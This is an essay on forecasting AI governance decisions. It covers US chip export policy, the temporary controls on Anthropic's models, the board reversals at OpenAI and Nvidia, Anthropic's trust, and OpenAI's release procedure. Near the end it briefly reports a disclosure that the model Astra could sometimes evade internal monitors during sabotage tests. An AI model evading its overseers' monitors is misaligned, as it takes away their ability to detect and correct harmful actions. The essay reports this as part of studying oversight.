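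Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for China to stay just within the earlier export limits. After the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January with a cheap model, lawmakers from both parties asked the new Trump administration to restrict the chip. Howard Lutnick promised at his confirmation hearing as commerce secretary to be tough on such sales. In early April, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club, and on April 9 NPR reported that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20. The same day, according to Nvidia's filing, the government told the company that it would need a license to sell the chip to China. Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion.

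On May 13, two days before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. A week earlier, the Commerce Department had called the rule too complex and bureaucratic. Nvidia and some of the countries facing caps had lobbied for the rescission. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) describes the formal repeal, which came only in November 2026. Because the rule remained in force on paper but unenforced for eighteen months, a forecaster would have needed to specify whether a question was about the written rule or its enforcement.

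In June 2025, during trade talks in which the United States was seeking Chinese rare earths, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said high-end Nvidia chips were not on offer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on July 10. Four days later, the company announced that the government had promised to license the H20 after all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then called the controls a "negotiating chip". Huang and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that if Chinese companies couldn't buy American chips, they would build on Huawei's, and American technology would lose its place as the world's standard. Opponents replied that a shortage of computing power was China's main handicap in AI.

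Huang met Trump again on August 6, and BIS began issuing the licenses two days later. The Financial Times soon reported that, in exchange for the licenses, Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated it down. Officials had not mentioned any payment in July. The deal was legally questionable because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids charging fees for export licenses.

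Trump next considered allowing sales of more powerful chips to China. Before meeting its leader, Xi Jinping, on October 30, he said they might discuss Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell line. The Wall Street Journal later reported that advisers including Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had talked him out of raising it. In early November Trump said China wouldn't get the most advanced chips. On November 24 Lutnick said it was up to the president whether to allow sales of the H200, which is older and weaker than Blackwell but far stronger than the H20. On December 8, five days after another meeting with Huang, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. Senators from both parties objected.

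BIS turned the announcement into a rule on January 13, 2026. It would review license applications for the H200 case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, subject to limits on volume and to testing in the United States. The next day Trump imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to China. Collecting the money on import got around the ban on export taxes.

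The direction changed on November 16, 2026, when BIS issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries' data centers. The rule came days after Huang resigned over reports about his personal life, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). It requires licenses for shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). That article quoted the Wall Street Journal, which called the rule "long-awaited" and a sign of the Huang affair's influence. American companies' own data centers in those five countries are exempt, according to Gayed's headline summary.

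The rule took effect on November 19. Companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a report on the research firm of that name. The firm counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers had delayed or canceled since then. Lawmakers had pressed for the change. The House passed a bill in January to control remote access, and House Democrats were seeking records on a suspected diversion of chips through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

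### Forecasting the chip decisions

A forecaster could have compared each step with what officials were saying shortly before it:

| Step | What officials had said or done | Who mainly decided | Was that a good guide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Tightened controls every year | White House staff and BIS | Yes |
| H20 license, April 2025 | Lutnick promised toughness | Commerce | Yes |
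| Diffusion rule dropped, May 2025 | Commerce called it too complex | Commerce | Yes |
| H20 allowed, July 2025 | Hassett said it was not on offer | Trump | No |
| 15% share, August 2025 | Promised licenses, with no payment | Trump | No |
| H200 allowed, December 2025 | Trump ruled out only the best chips | Trump | Partly |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Trump's announcement | BIS | Yes |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Awaited for some time | BIS | On direction, not on date |

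Officials' statements were a decent guide to the department's decisions but a poor guide to Trump's. There are only eight cases, though, and the third column involves some guesswork. For example, Commerce probably asked the White House before restricting the H20 in April.

The timing was very hard to predict. The steps in the table fell in six of the twelve months of 2025, so a forecaster asked each month whether a big change was coming could hardly have done better than a coin toss. Forecasting no change, which usually works well for regulation, was nearly useless here.

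Trump's aims were a better guide to export policy than his officials' denials. He liked deals, wanted something from China and wanted the government to be paid. From July 2025 to January 2026, every step in the table loosened the limits on China, and the government's cut rose from nothing to 15% and then 25%. Someone who had noticed this pattern in September could have assigned a fairly high probability to another sale with a larger cut, without knowing which chip or which week. Reading Trump literally also helped, since "not the most advanced" did not rule out selling the H200.

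Forecasting US policy was not enough to predict how many chips would be sold. One person in Washington could permit the sales, but they also needed the agreement of the Chinese government, which discouraged its companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter after the August deal.

### Who could move the president

In July, August and December 2025, Trump changed course within five days of meeting Huang. The timing is evidence that Huang could steer the policy, but it isn't conclusive, because he probably asked for meetings when a decision was near, and other meetings led to nothing visible. He had also dined at Trump's club just before the April restriction. The October episode suggests that Trump's advisers could also change his mind, in that case by speaking to him before Xi did.

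Almost everyone else had trouble influencing the decision. Senators who opposed the sales could hold hearings and write letters, but a law to stop the sales needed both houses and probably the president's signature. One attempt, a measure to give American buyers first claim on advanced chips, was left out of the annual defense bill in December 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it. The opponents succeeded in November 2026, the week after a scandal led Huang, the person best placed to argue for the sales, to resign.

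A few people therefore had great influence over chip policy, and others had almost none. That also made the policy harder to forecast from outside, since Huang's meetings usually became public only as they happened or afterward.

### The controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the administration applied export controls to AI models themselves. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported.

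Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented" in an interview with the website Just Security.

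Almost nobody could have forecast the order a week ahead. Some trouble was foreseeable, because the administration had already fallen out with Anthropic in February over the company's limits on military use of its models. But forecasters had no earlier cases from which to estimate a base rate, and the government had published no rule that the release would break. A recent executive order had set up only a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. A forecast of 2% would have seemed reasonable, and it would have scored 0.96.

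Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the administration's approach as a "shadow AI policy" made case by case, and reported the industry's worry that companies without clear rules can find themselves "navigating personalities and broader politics as much as policy." Its account of who mattered that week supports this worry. Lutnick signed the letter, though until recently people had described him as out of favor. Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent, whose department doesn't oversee AI testing. Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, disagreed over who should lead the response. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, openly disliked Anthropic. Sacks had stepped back, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave.

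This decision seems to fit Allison's bargaining model better than a model of one mind that an observer can study. Several officials with different jobs and rivalries were involved, and the president could overrule them all. Even a forecaster who knew Trump's views on AI well, including his opposition to regulating it, would have guessed wrong.

The episode lasted 18 days, and its ending was quicker and somewhat easier to predict. Once Anthropic had pulled the models, American customers were losing access along with foreigners, and both sides had reasons to settle. By June 27 the government had partially lifted the ban and was choosing which companies got access (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude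 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Here too, influence depended on access. Amazon could reach a cabinet member and Anthropic could negotiate with the department that had restricted it, but foreign customers could do very little. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, complained that it had removed the best American models from foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly." By late June OpenAI, evidently having learned from the dispute, had agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model. The next dispute of this kind might therefore take place before a release, when outsiders would see even less of it.

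## Boards and chief executives: OpenAI in 2023 and Nvidia in 2026

Zuckerberg can replace any Meta director who objects to his plans. Most chief executives are less secure, because a board can dismiss them in one meeting without asking staff or shareholders. That power gives forecasters reason to take boards' decisions seriously, but at two of the most important AI companies the chief executive left and was back within two weeks. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023 and agreed to take him back four days later. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12, 2026, and the board reinstated him on November 23.

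### Four votes out of six

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive or a fellow director. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft had no seat on the board, although it had committed about $13 billion. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of AI that benefits humanity. OpenAI had warned investors that they might be wise to think of their money as a donation.

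| Director | Main job | On November 17 | After Altman's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Dismissed | Chief executive again, with no board seat until March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president and the board's chair | Removed from the board | President again, with no board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | Voted for dismissal | Left the board |
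| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the website Quora | Voted for dismissal | Stayed |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at a Georgetown University think tank | Voted for dismissal | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted for dismissal | Left the board |

Four votes were enough because the board had shrunk from nine members to six during 2023. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had left, and the remaining members hadn't agreed on replacements. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. The vacancies were public, but few outsiders knew that Sutskever, one of the two executives on the board besides Altman, wanted him gone.

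### From Friday to Tuesday

On Thursday, November 16, Altman was speaking at an Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. Around noon on Friday he joined a video call, where the other directors except Brockman told him he was fired. They had told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, the night before that she would be interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the firing a few minutes before the public did.

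The board said it fired Altman because he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with it (O'Brien, 2023), but gave no example. According to AI Business' *OpenAI Fires CEO Sam Altman*, the directors expected Brockman to give up his board seat and stay on as president. He quit within hours, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including research director Jakub Pachocki.

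On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in communication, not over malfeasance, finances or safety. This ruled out most of the reasons that might have persuaded staff to support the directors. Investors began pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, so many staff stood to lose a lot of money if the company fell apart.

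Altman came to the office on Sunday, wearing a guest badge, to negotiate. Murati was trying to rehire him by then. The talks stalled over who would sit on a new board, and that night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. According to Sutskever's deposition, the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, but no merger followed. Minutes before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at Microsoft and that their colleagues were welcome to join.

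By Monday morning about 500 employees had signed a letter to the board, and by that evening more than 700 of about 770 had. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Shear promised an independent investigation and reportedly told the directors he would leave if they couldn't document their reasons.

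Late on Tuesday the 21st, San Francisco time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new three-person board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would be chair, and the other members would be Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Microsoft later got a nonvoting observer. Murati and Shear had each served as interim chief executive for about two days.

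The staff didn't get everything they asked for in their letter. Once Altman and Brockman were off the board it had four members, and when Sutskever changed sides the other three were still a majority. They couldn't be replaced unless they agreed, and they won concessions in return. D'Angelo stayed, Altman and Brockman lost their seats, and Altman accepted an inquiry into his conduct. WilmerHale, the law firm that ran the inquiry, reported in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman rejoined the board that month.

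### The evidence under oath

Outsiders learned much of the board's side of the story two and a half years later, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, had sued over its turn toward profit. Most of the people involved were called as witnesses.

Toner testified by video that a starting point for the decision was Sutskever confiding his concerns about Altman, according to The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*. Sutskever told the court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to RTÉ. In his deposition, he had described a 52-page memo based mostly on material from Murati. Murati's complaints were mostly that Altman told different people opposite things, and one involved a safety review.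 She also said he was deceptive at times, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

McCauley described a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. She said the directors doubted that they were really overseeing the for-profit company at a time when the stakes for safety were rising. According to her account in The Mendocino Voice (2026), the directors heard after the dismissal that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been an "evil coup." This report is secondhand, but it fits with how fast the staff organized.

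Altman denied the central charge, saying "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He blamed misunderstandings and criticized how the directors had handled the matter. No witness in the trial was neutral. Musk owns a competitor, Sutskever and Murati had both left to found their own AI companies, and Altman's job was at stake. Still, three people who had worked with Altman in different roles described much the same conduct, so it is fairly likely that the directors believed their stated reason and weren't hiding another.

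One trial exhibit shows how weak the board's position was. Murati, whom the directors had picked to replace Altman, was discussing the ouster with him as it happened. Altman texted her to ask whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The claims concerned OpenAI's commercial turn, so the verdict doesn't show whether the board was right to dismiss Altman in 2023, but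 it did mean that Musk, a very rich outsider, also failed to remove him.

### Why the dismissal was a surprise and the return less of one

On November 16, a forecaster would have had little evidence that Altman would lose his job that month. He had presented at OpenAI's first developer conference less than two weeks earlier, the company was growing fast, and boards rarely dismiss a successful founder. A forecast of 1% would have been sensible, but its Brier score would have been 0.98, nearly the worst possible. Better sources wouldn't have helped much, because even Brockman, who chaired the board, didn't know the dismissal was coming.

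The important information outsiders lacked was the evidence the directors shared. Altman and Brockman would have voted against dismissing Altman, so dismissal needed the votes of all four other directors. If each of the four had an independent 30% chance of favoring it, the chance that all did was under 1%. If the shared evidence had raised each director's chance to 90%, the chance that all did was 66%. An outsider who knew how many votes were needed could still underestimate the chance of dismissal by a factor of about eighty, because the directors' views were correlated through documents that nobody else had seen.

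Altman's return was different because the people deciding it argued in public, and by Monday night an outsider knew nearly as much as Shear did. Nadella posted his offer, employees published their letter, reporters updated the signature count through the day, and prediction markets traded on the outcome.

Even so, the forecast would have changed sharply from day to day. A reasonable forecaster might have put Altman's chance of returning at 5% on Friday, 50% on Saturday night when the press reported talks, 20% early on Monday after Shear's appointment and the Microsoft announcement, and 75% on Monday night. Those forecasts score 0.90, 0.25, 0.64 and 0.06, so the return became easy to predict only in the last day or so.

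Microsoft's offer looked at first like the end of Altman's time at OpenAI, but it probably did more than anything else to bring him back. Each employee's choice depended on what the others would do. Suppose staying is worth 100 to an employee if most colleagues stay and 10 if most leave, and that quitting to look for another job is worth 30. With *p* as the chance that most colleagues leave, staying is worth

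100(1 − *p*) + 10*p*

and the employee quits only if *p* is above 78%. Now Microsoft offers everyone a job worth 70. The break-even point drops to 33%. Every new signature then raised *p* for those who hadn't signed, and the letter filled up in a day.

Signing a letter is easier than changing jobs, and some people presumably signed because everyone around them had. The directors couldn't know how many would really have left, but the threat could sway them as long as they thought enough people might.

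### The same five days in three models

Allison's Model I, which treats the board as one rational actor, makes sense of the dismissal, since a board can't do its job if it can't trust what its chief executive tells it. The model is worse at explaining why the board acted without a detailed explanation ready or a successor committed to the plan. To explain that, one has to add that the directors badly underestimated the revolt, which a forecaster couldn't have inferred from their goals.

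Model I explains the reversal better. By Monday, the directors could settle and keep a weakened say over the technology, or hold out and have none, because the staff were going to keep building AI at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could overrule anyone. A board that cared about the mission therefore had good reason to settle, even though, according to the staff letter, directors had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission," which, taken literally, suggested they would hold out.

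Model II gave the wrong forecast for November 17, that Altman would stay because he had been chief executive the day before. It was right about the interim appointment, since boards usually promote a deputy, and it was useful again over the weekend. OpenAI's daily work ran through executives whom Altman had hired and who were used to answering to him. The directors were mostly part-timers with no staff of their own. They had replaced the chief executive without changing how the company worked, so a gradual return to the old arrangement was fairly likely.

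Model III, the bargaining model, explains the most. Sutskever was both a director and an executive. He acted as a director on Friday, but by Monday, with his whole research department threatening to leave, he was acting as an executive. Murati made a similar shift. Neither side had asked for the final deal at the start, which is typical of bargaining. But the evidence (the memo, Toner's account and Sutskever's count of friendly directors) came out in 2025 and 2026, too late for anyone forecasting in 2023.

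### Nvidia's eleven days

Nvidia is a more ordinary company than OpenAI, with no nonprofit parent and one vote per share. Huang, a co-founder, owned less than 4% of the shares, so he had no legal means of forcing the board to keep him.

Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, linked Huang's resignation to reports of alleged affairs, including one with a woman whom US officials suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that she was a Chinese asset. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, noted that the board's chair had said a few days before the vote that the board "does not intend" to reinstate him. On Sunday, November 22, Trump posted that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang. The next day the directors voted unanimously to make him president, chief executive and a director again, effective immediately.

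*Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Brief Exit* (International Business Times, 2026) gave the board's reasons for reinstating Huang as his candor, support from the market, and the absence of a security risk. OpenAI's directors had cited a lack of candor as their reason for dismissing Altman. Nvidia's directors were confident that Huang's return "poses no national security risk", as quoted in *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Combs, 2026). They had talked with Huang and heard from senior US officials before voting.

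Trump claimed credit for Huang's return, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). He posted on Sunday and the reversal came on Monday, but this timing is weaker evidence of his influence than it seems. The board had consulted senior officials and discussed terms with Huang, which probably took longer than a night. Just before the announcement, Trump told a PBS reporter that Huang was "back where he should be", then corrected himself to say that he hopefully would be soon. So Trump knew what was coming, at least by then, and his Sunday post may have been partly a prediction.

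The government's less public role was probably more important. The concern about Huang was about security, and the directors could not investigate Chinese intelligence themselves. Orton reported that, according to a post by Trump, the attorney general knew of nothing to suggest Huang had broken the law and saw no security risk in reinstating him. If officials had told the board the opposite, it could hardly have reinstated him, so they had something close to a veto, though no company rule gave them one. Nvidia also needed the administration's permission to sell its chips to China, and the Commerce Department had tightened the rules four days after Huang resigned. Directors in that position would notice what the president wanted, whether or not he posted about it.

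A forecaster who took the chair at their word and gave Huang a 10% chance of returning would have a Brier score of 0.81. Raising the forecast to 70% after Trump's post would have improved the score to 0.09. The chair's wording left room for him to return, because "does not intend" describes only the board's plans that week. At Meta, too, a small qualification of this kind was a better guide than the headline.

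CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board* (2026) quoted a governance expert who saw a "lack of courage" in the decision. That may be fair, but a board that had learned something reassuring in those eleven days would have acted the same way, and the two cases are hard to tell apart from outside. Trump said that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation of whether it had complied with export controls, so the matter wasn't closed.

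### What a board's legal powers tell a forecaster

OpenAI's directors had some real authority, meaning the ability to make a decision hold. They removed Altman, kept him out for four days, and set conditions for his return that lasted months, but they couldn't keep a successor in place. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they also depended on subordinates for their information. Sutskever and Murati, who had supplied most of it, both signed the letter to bring Altman back despite their complaints about him. Nvidia's directors had the authority to say yes, but nobody knows whether they could have kept saying no.

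Legal powers still tell a forecaster a good deal about what is possible, and they identify whose consent a settlement needs. That is why D'Angelo kept his seat. They are a poor guide to how long a decision will last, so it helps to ask two questions instead of one:

P(chief executive gone a month from now) = P(board removes them) × P(the removal holds)

Lawyers can help with the first number. The second depends on people who have no vote.

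OpenAI and Nvidia don't justify putting that second number near zero. Reversals are famous because they are unusual, while a firing that sticks gets about a week of coverage. In June 2017, Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive after several large investors demanded it. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition for his return, but Uber had well over 10,000, and the investors opposed it. He kept a seat on the board but didn't return as chief executive. By contrast, when the board of Market Basket, a supermarket chain in New England, dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas in 2014, workers and customers emptied the stores for weeks until he was able to buy the company.

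These four cases were picked because they are memorable, so they can't give a base rate. They do suggest that a board's removal of a chief executive may not last if most of the staff object, they have somewhere else to go together, and the big investors agree with them. At Uber only a minority of the staff objected, and the investors didn't agree with them. At OpenAI all three conditions were in place by Monday morning, and most of them could be checked online.

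The OpenAI case is discouraging for anyone trying to change who runs a lab, because persuading four directors was enough to dismiss Altman but not to replace him. A campaigner would also have needed to win over the staff or Microsoft, which is much harder than persuading four people who already have doubts.

### Anthropic's trust, before any test

Three weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, lawyers who had helped Anthropic design a different arrangement described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023). Five trustees held a special class of shares, with almost no monetary value, that let them elect some of the company's directors. At first they could elect one director out of five, and the number was to grow with time and fundraising until they chose a majority. They have had the right to elect four of seven since February 2026.

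Anthropic picked the first trustees. Since then the trustees, after consulting the company, have chosen their own successors for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They can ask for any information they reasonably need, though the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential data. According to Lichtenberg, the trustees as of October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security; the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty.

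In its 2026 securities filing, Anthropic describes the trust's main power as electing and removing those four directors. The trust has no vote on other shareholder matters. Anthropic also says in the filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. So except for release decisions that need their approval under Anthropic's safety policy, the trustees act through the directors they appoint. One of the four seats also needs an additional approval, as Zinner (2026) noted in *Anthropic After the IPO*. If the founders' side could withhold it, the trust would freely choose only three of the seven directors.

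People have disputed from the start whether others can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley and colleagues wrote that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and called this a failsafe. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treated the same provision as a reason to doubt the trust's power, since Anthropic had not published the details and shareholders might be able to cancel anything they disliked. In early October 2026, loops found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished. After the filing came out, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

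Suppose Anthropic were in OpenAI's position, with the trust's directors having lost confidence in Dario Amodei and everyone else on the board backing him. Amodei presumably couldn't vote on his own dismissal, which would leave six votes. Since three against three isn't a majority, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote to dismiss him. If each were 80% likely to do so, independently, the chance that all four would is 41%. An empty seat or one hesitant director could decide the outcome, and the trust had a vacancy from May, when Jay Kreps resigned, until at least October.

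If Anthropic's board fired its chief executive, the decision might be reversed even faster than it was at OpenAI. OpenAI's employees had no formal say and had to threaten to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees could use their votes against the trust itself, so they might not need a threat. But a reversal could also be harder, because the trustees can replace a director who wavers, as Sutskever did at OpenAI, and they don't work alongside several thousand angry colleagues. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders, who would then matter a lot.

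The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which is meant to keep them independent. Toner and McCauley had no shares in OpenAI either, but that didn't protect them from pressure, because the threat they faced was to the company and its mission, not to their own finances. Anthropic's trustees would be open to the same threat, and large partners could add to it without any votes. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company in nonvoting shares, and Zinner pointed out that suppliers also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing. There is no sign that any supplier has used such a contract to apply pressure, but Microsoft hadn't applied that kind of pressure at OpenAI before that Sunday night either.

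The founders' share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust's power should grow as founders leave. Mowshowitz expects it to end up running Anthropic, though more as a body for good governance than for AI safety. So far the trust has elected directors but isn't known to have removed one. If its trustees replace a director whom Amodei wanted to keep, and the replacement is still there a year later, forecasters will have much better evidence of the trust's authority than anything in the filing.

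## Safety committees and written release rules inside labs

A large lab now decides every few weeks whether to release a model, while a board might consider dismissing its chief executive once in a decade. OpenAI and Anthropic use written rules and standing committees to make release decisions. Allison's Model II suggests that this should make the decisions easy to forecast, at least for someone who can see the facts that trigger the routine.

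Defenders claim that the rules bind the company, or at least make any departure from them visible. Critics claim that companies rewrite the rules as soon as they become a constraint.

### How OpenAI approves a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, internal agents that go well beyond existing capabilities, and smaller updates that turn out much more capable than expected. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

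Staff first run automated tests and send the results to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report. OpenAI has chosen in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to break the model. The group also weighs how good the tests were, so the scores alone don't determine its conclusion.

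If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards worked in tests, and what risk remains. "Severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group can then ask for more tests or recommend release, stronger safeguards, or a narrower release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so the group is probably more likely to recommend conditions on a release than to recommend against it.

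The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and may accept any remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and halt the release. Peters reported in The Verge in September 2024 that OpenAI had turned this committee into a board oversight body with the power to delay launches, as the committee had recommended. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases.

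The committee gets the last chance to reject new models. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), described it as having the final say over them, including Astra, which is true only in that sense.

Outsiders see much less of this than employees do:

| Step | Who acts | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and Capabilities Report | Staff | Results at launch for major releases, sometimes redacted |
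| Finding on the threshold | Safety Advisory Group | Usually the conclusion, at launch |
| Safeguards Report | Staff | Some information at launch, if the model is above the High threshold |
| Recommendation | Safety Advisory Group | Nothing promised, though employees can ask for a summary |
| Decision to release | Chief executive or delegate | The launch, with reasons |
| Review | Safety and Security Committee | Nothing promised |

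Forecasters would benefit if labs published earlier whether a model has crossed a new threshold. Suppose 30% of a lab's models cross one, 70% of those have adequate safeguards by the planned date and launch on time, and every other model launches on time. An outsider who knows only these rates gives each launch a 91% chance of being on time and averages a Brier score of 0.082. If the lab announces each crossing a month ahead, the outsider can give those models a 70% chance and the rest 100%, which lowers the average to 0.063, a skill score of 0.23 relative to the first forecast.

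The written text gives limited help in predicting the other uncertain step, judging whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI requires that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A critic's commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and to remove leadership's power to override the advisory group. Measurable thresholds would help a forecaster because they leave less to judgment. Removing the override might not make releases easier to predict, since the group's deliberations, like leadership's, are private.

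### Did the rules bind OpenAI?

A rule binds a company if it changes what the company does. Nobody can know what OpenAI would have done in the summer of 2026 without the framework, but the Astra case comes fairly close to a test, because the framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the day before. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal work with the model that didn't meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI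 hadn't yet rated Astra as Critical, so it could argue that the strict rule requiring a halt didn't apply.

OpenAI gave the formal rating on September 1, in the same post in which it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. By the time the rule on Critical models clearly applied, the company had already done what the rule demanded. This may have been good preparation, since the framework requires staff to start on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross the threshold. It also shows a weakness in any rule that depends on a rating, because the people bound by the rule choose when to give the rating.

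Still, the delay disrupted OpenAI's work. OpenAI wrote on August 18 that a significant number of Astra's workloads remained on hold. It had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and it restarted its largest run only on August 28. The framework wasn't the only cause, though. The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face hack, which didn't involve Astra, and OpenAI would presumably have tightened security after that even without written thresholds.

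OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. Its evidence that the safeguards were adequate included a test in which Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI accepted that weakness, but it could probably have delayed the model over it without violating the framework, so the framework constrained the procedure more than the result.

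On August 7, OpenAI's past behavior was a good guide for outside forecasters. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets California's and the EU's rules, mentions that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. At earlier thresholds, it had added safeguards and then launched. A forecaster who gave 80% to the Critical rating and 75% to a release by the end of September would have scored 0.04 and 0.06. The exact day was harder to forecast. The company declined to give a time frame on September 1, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and launched two days later.

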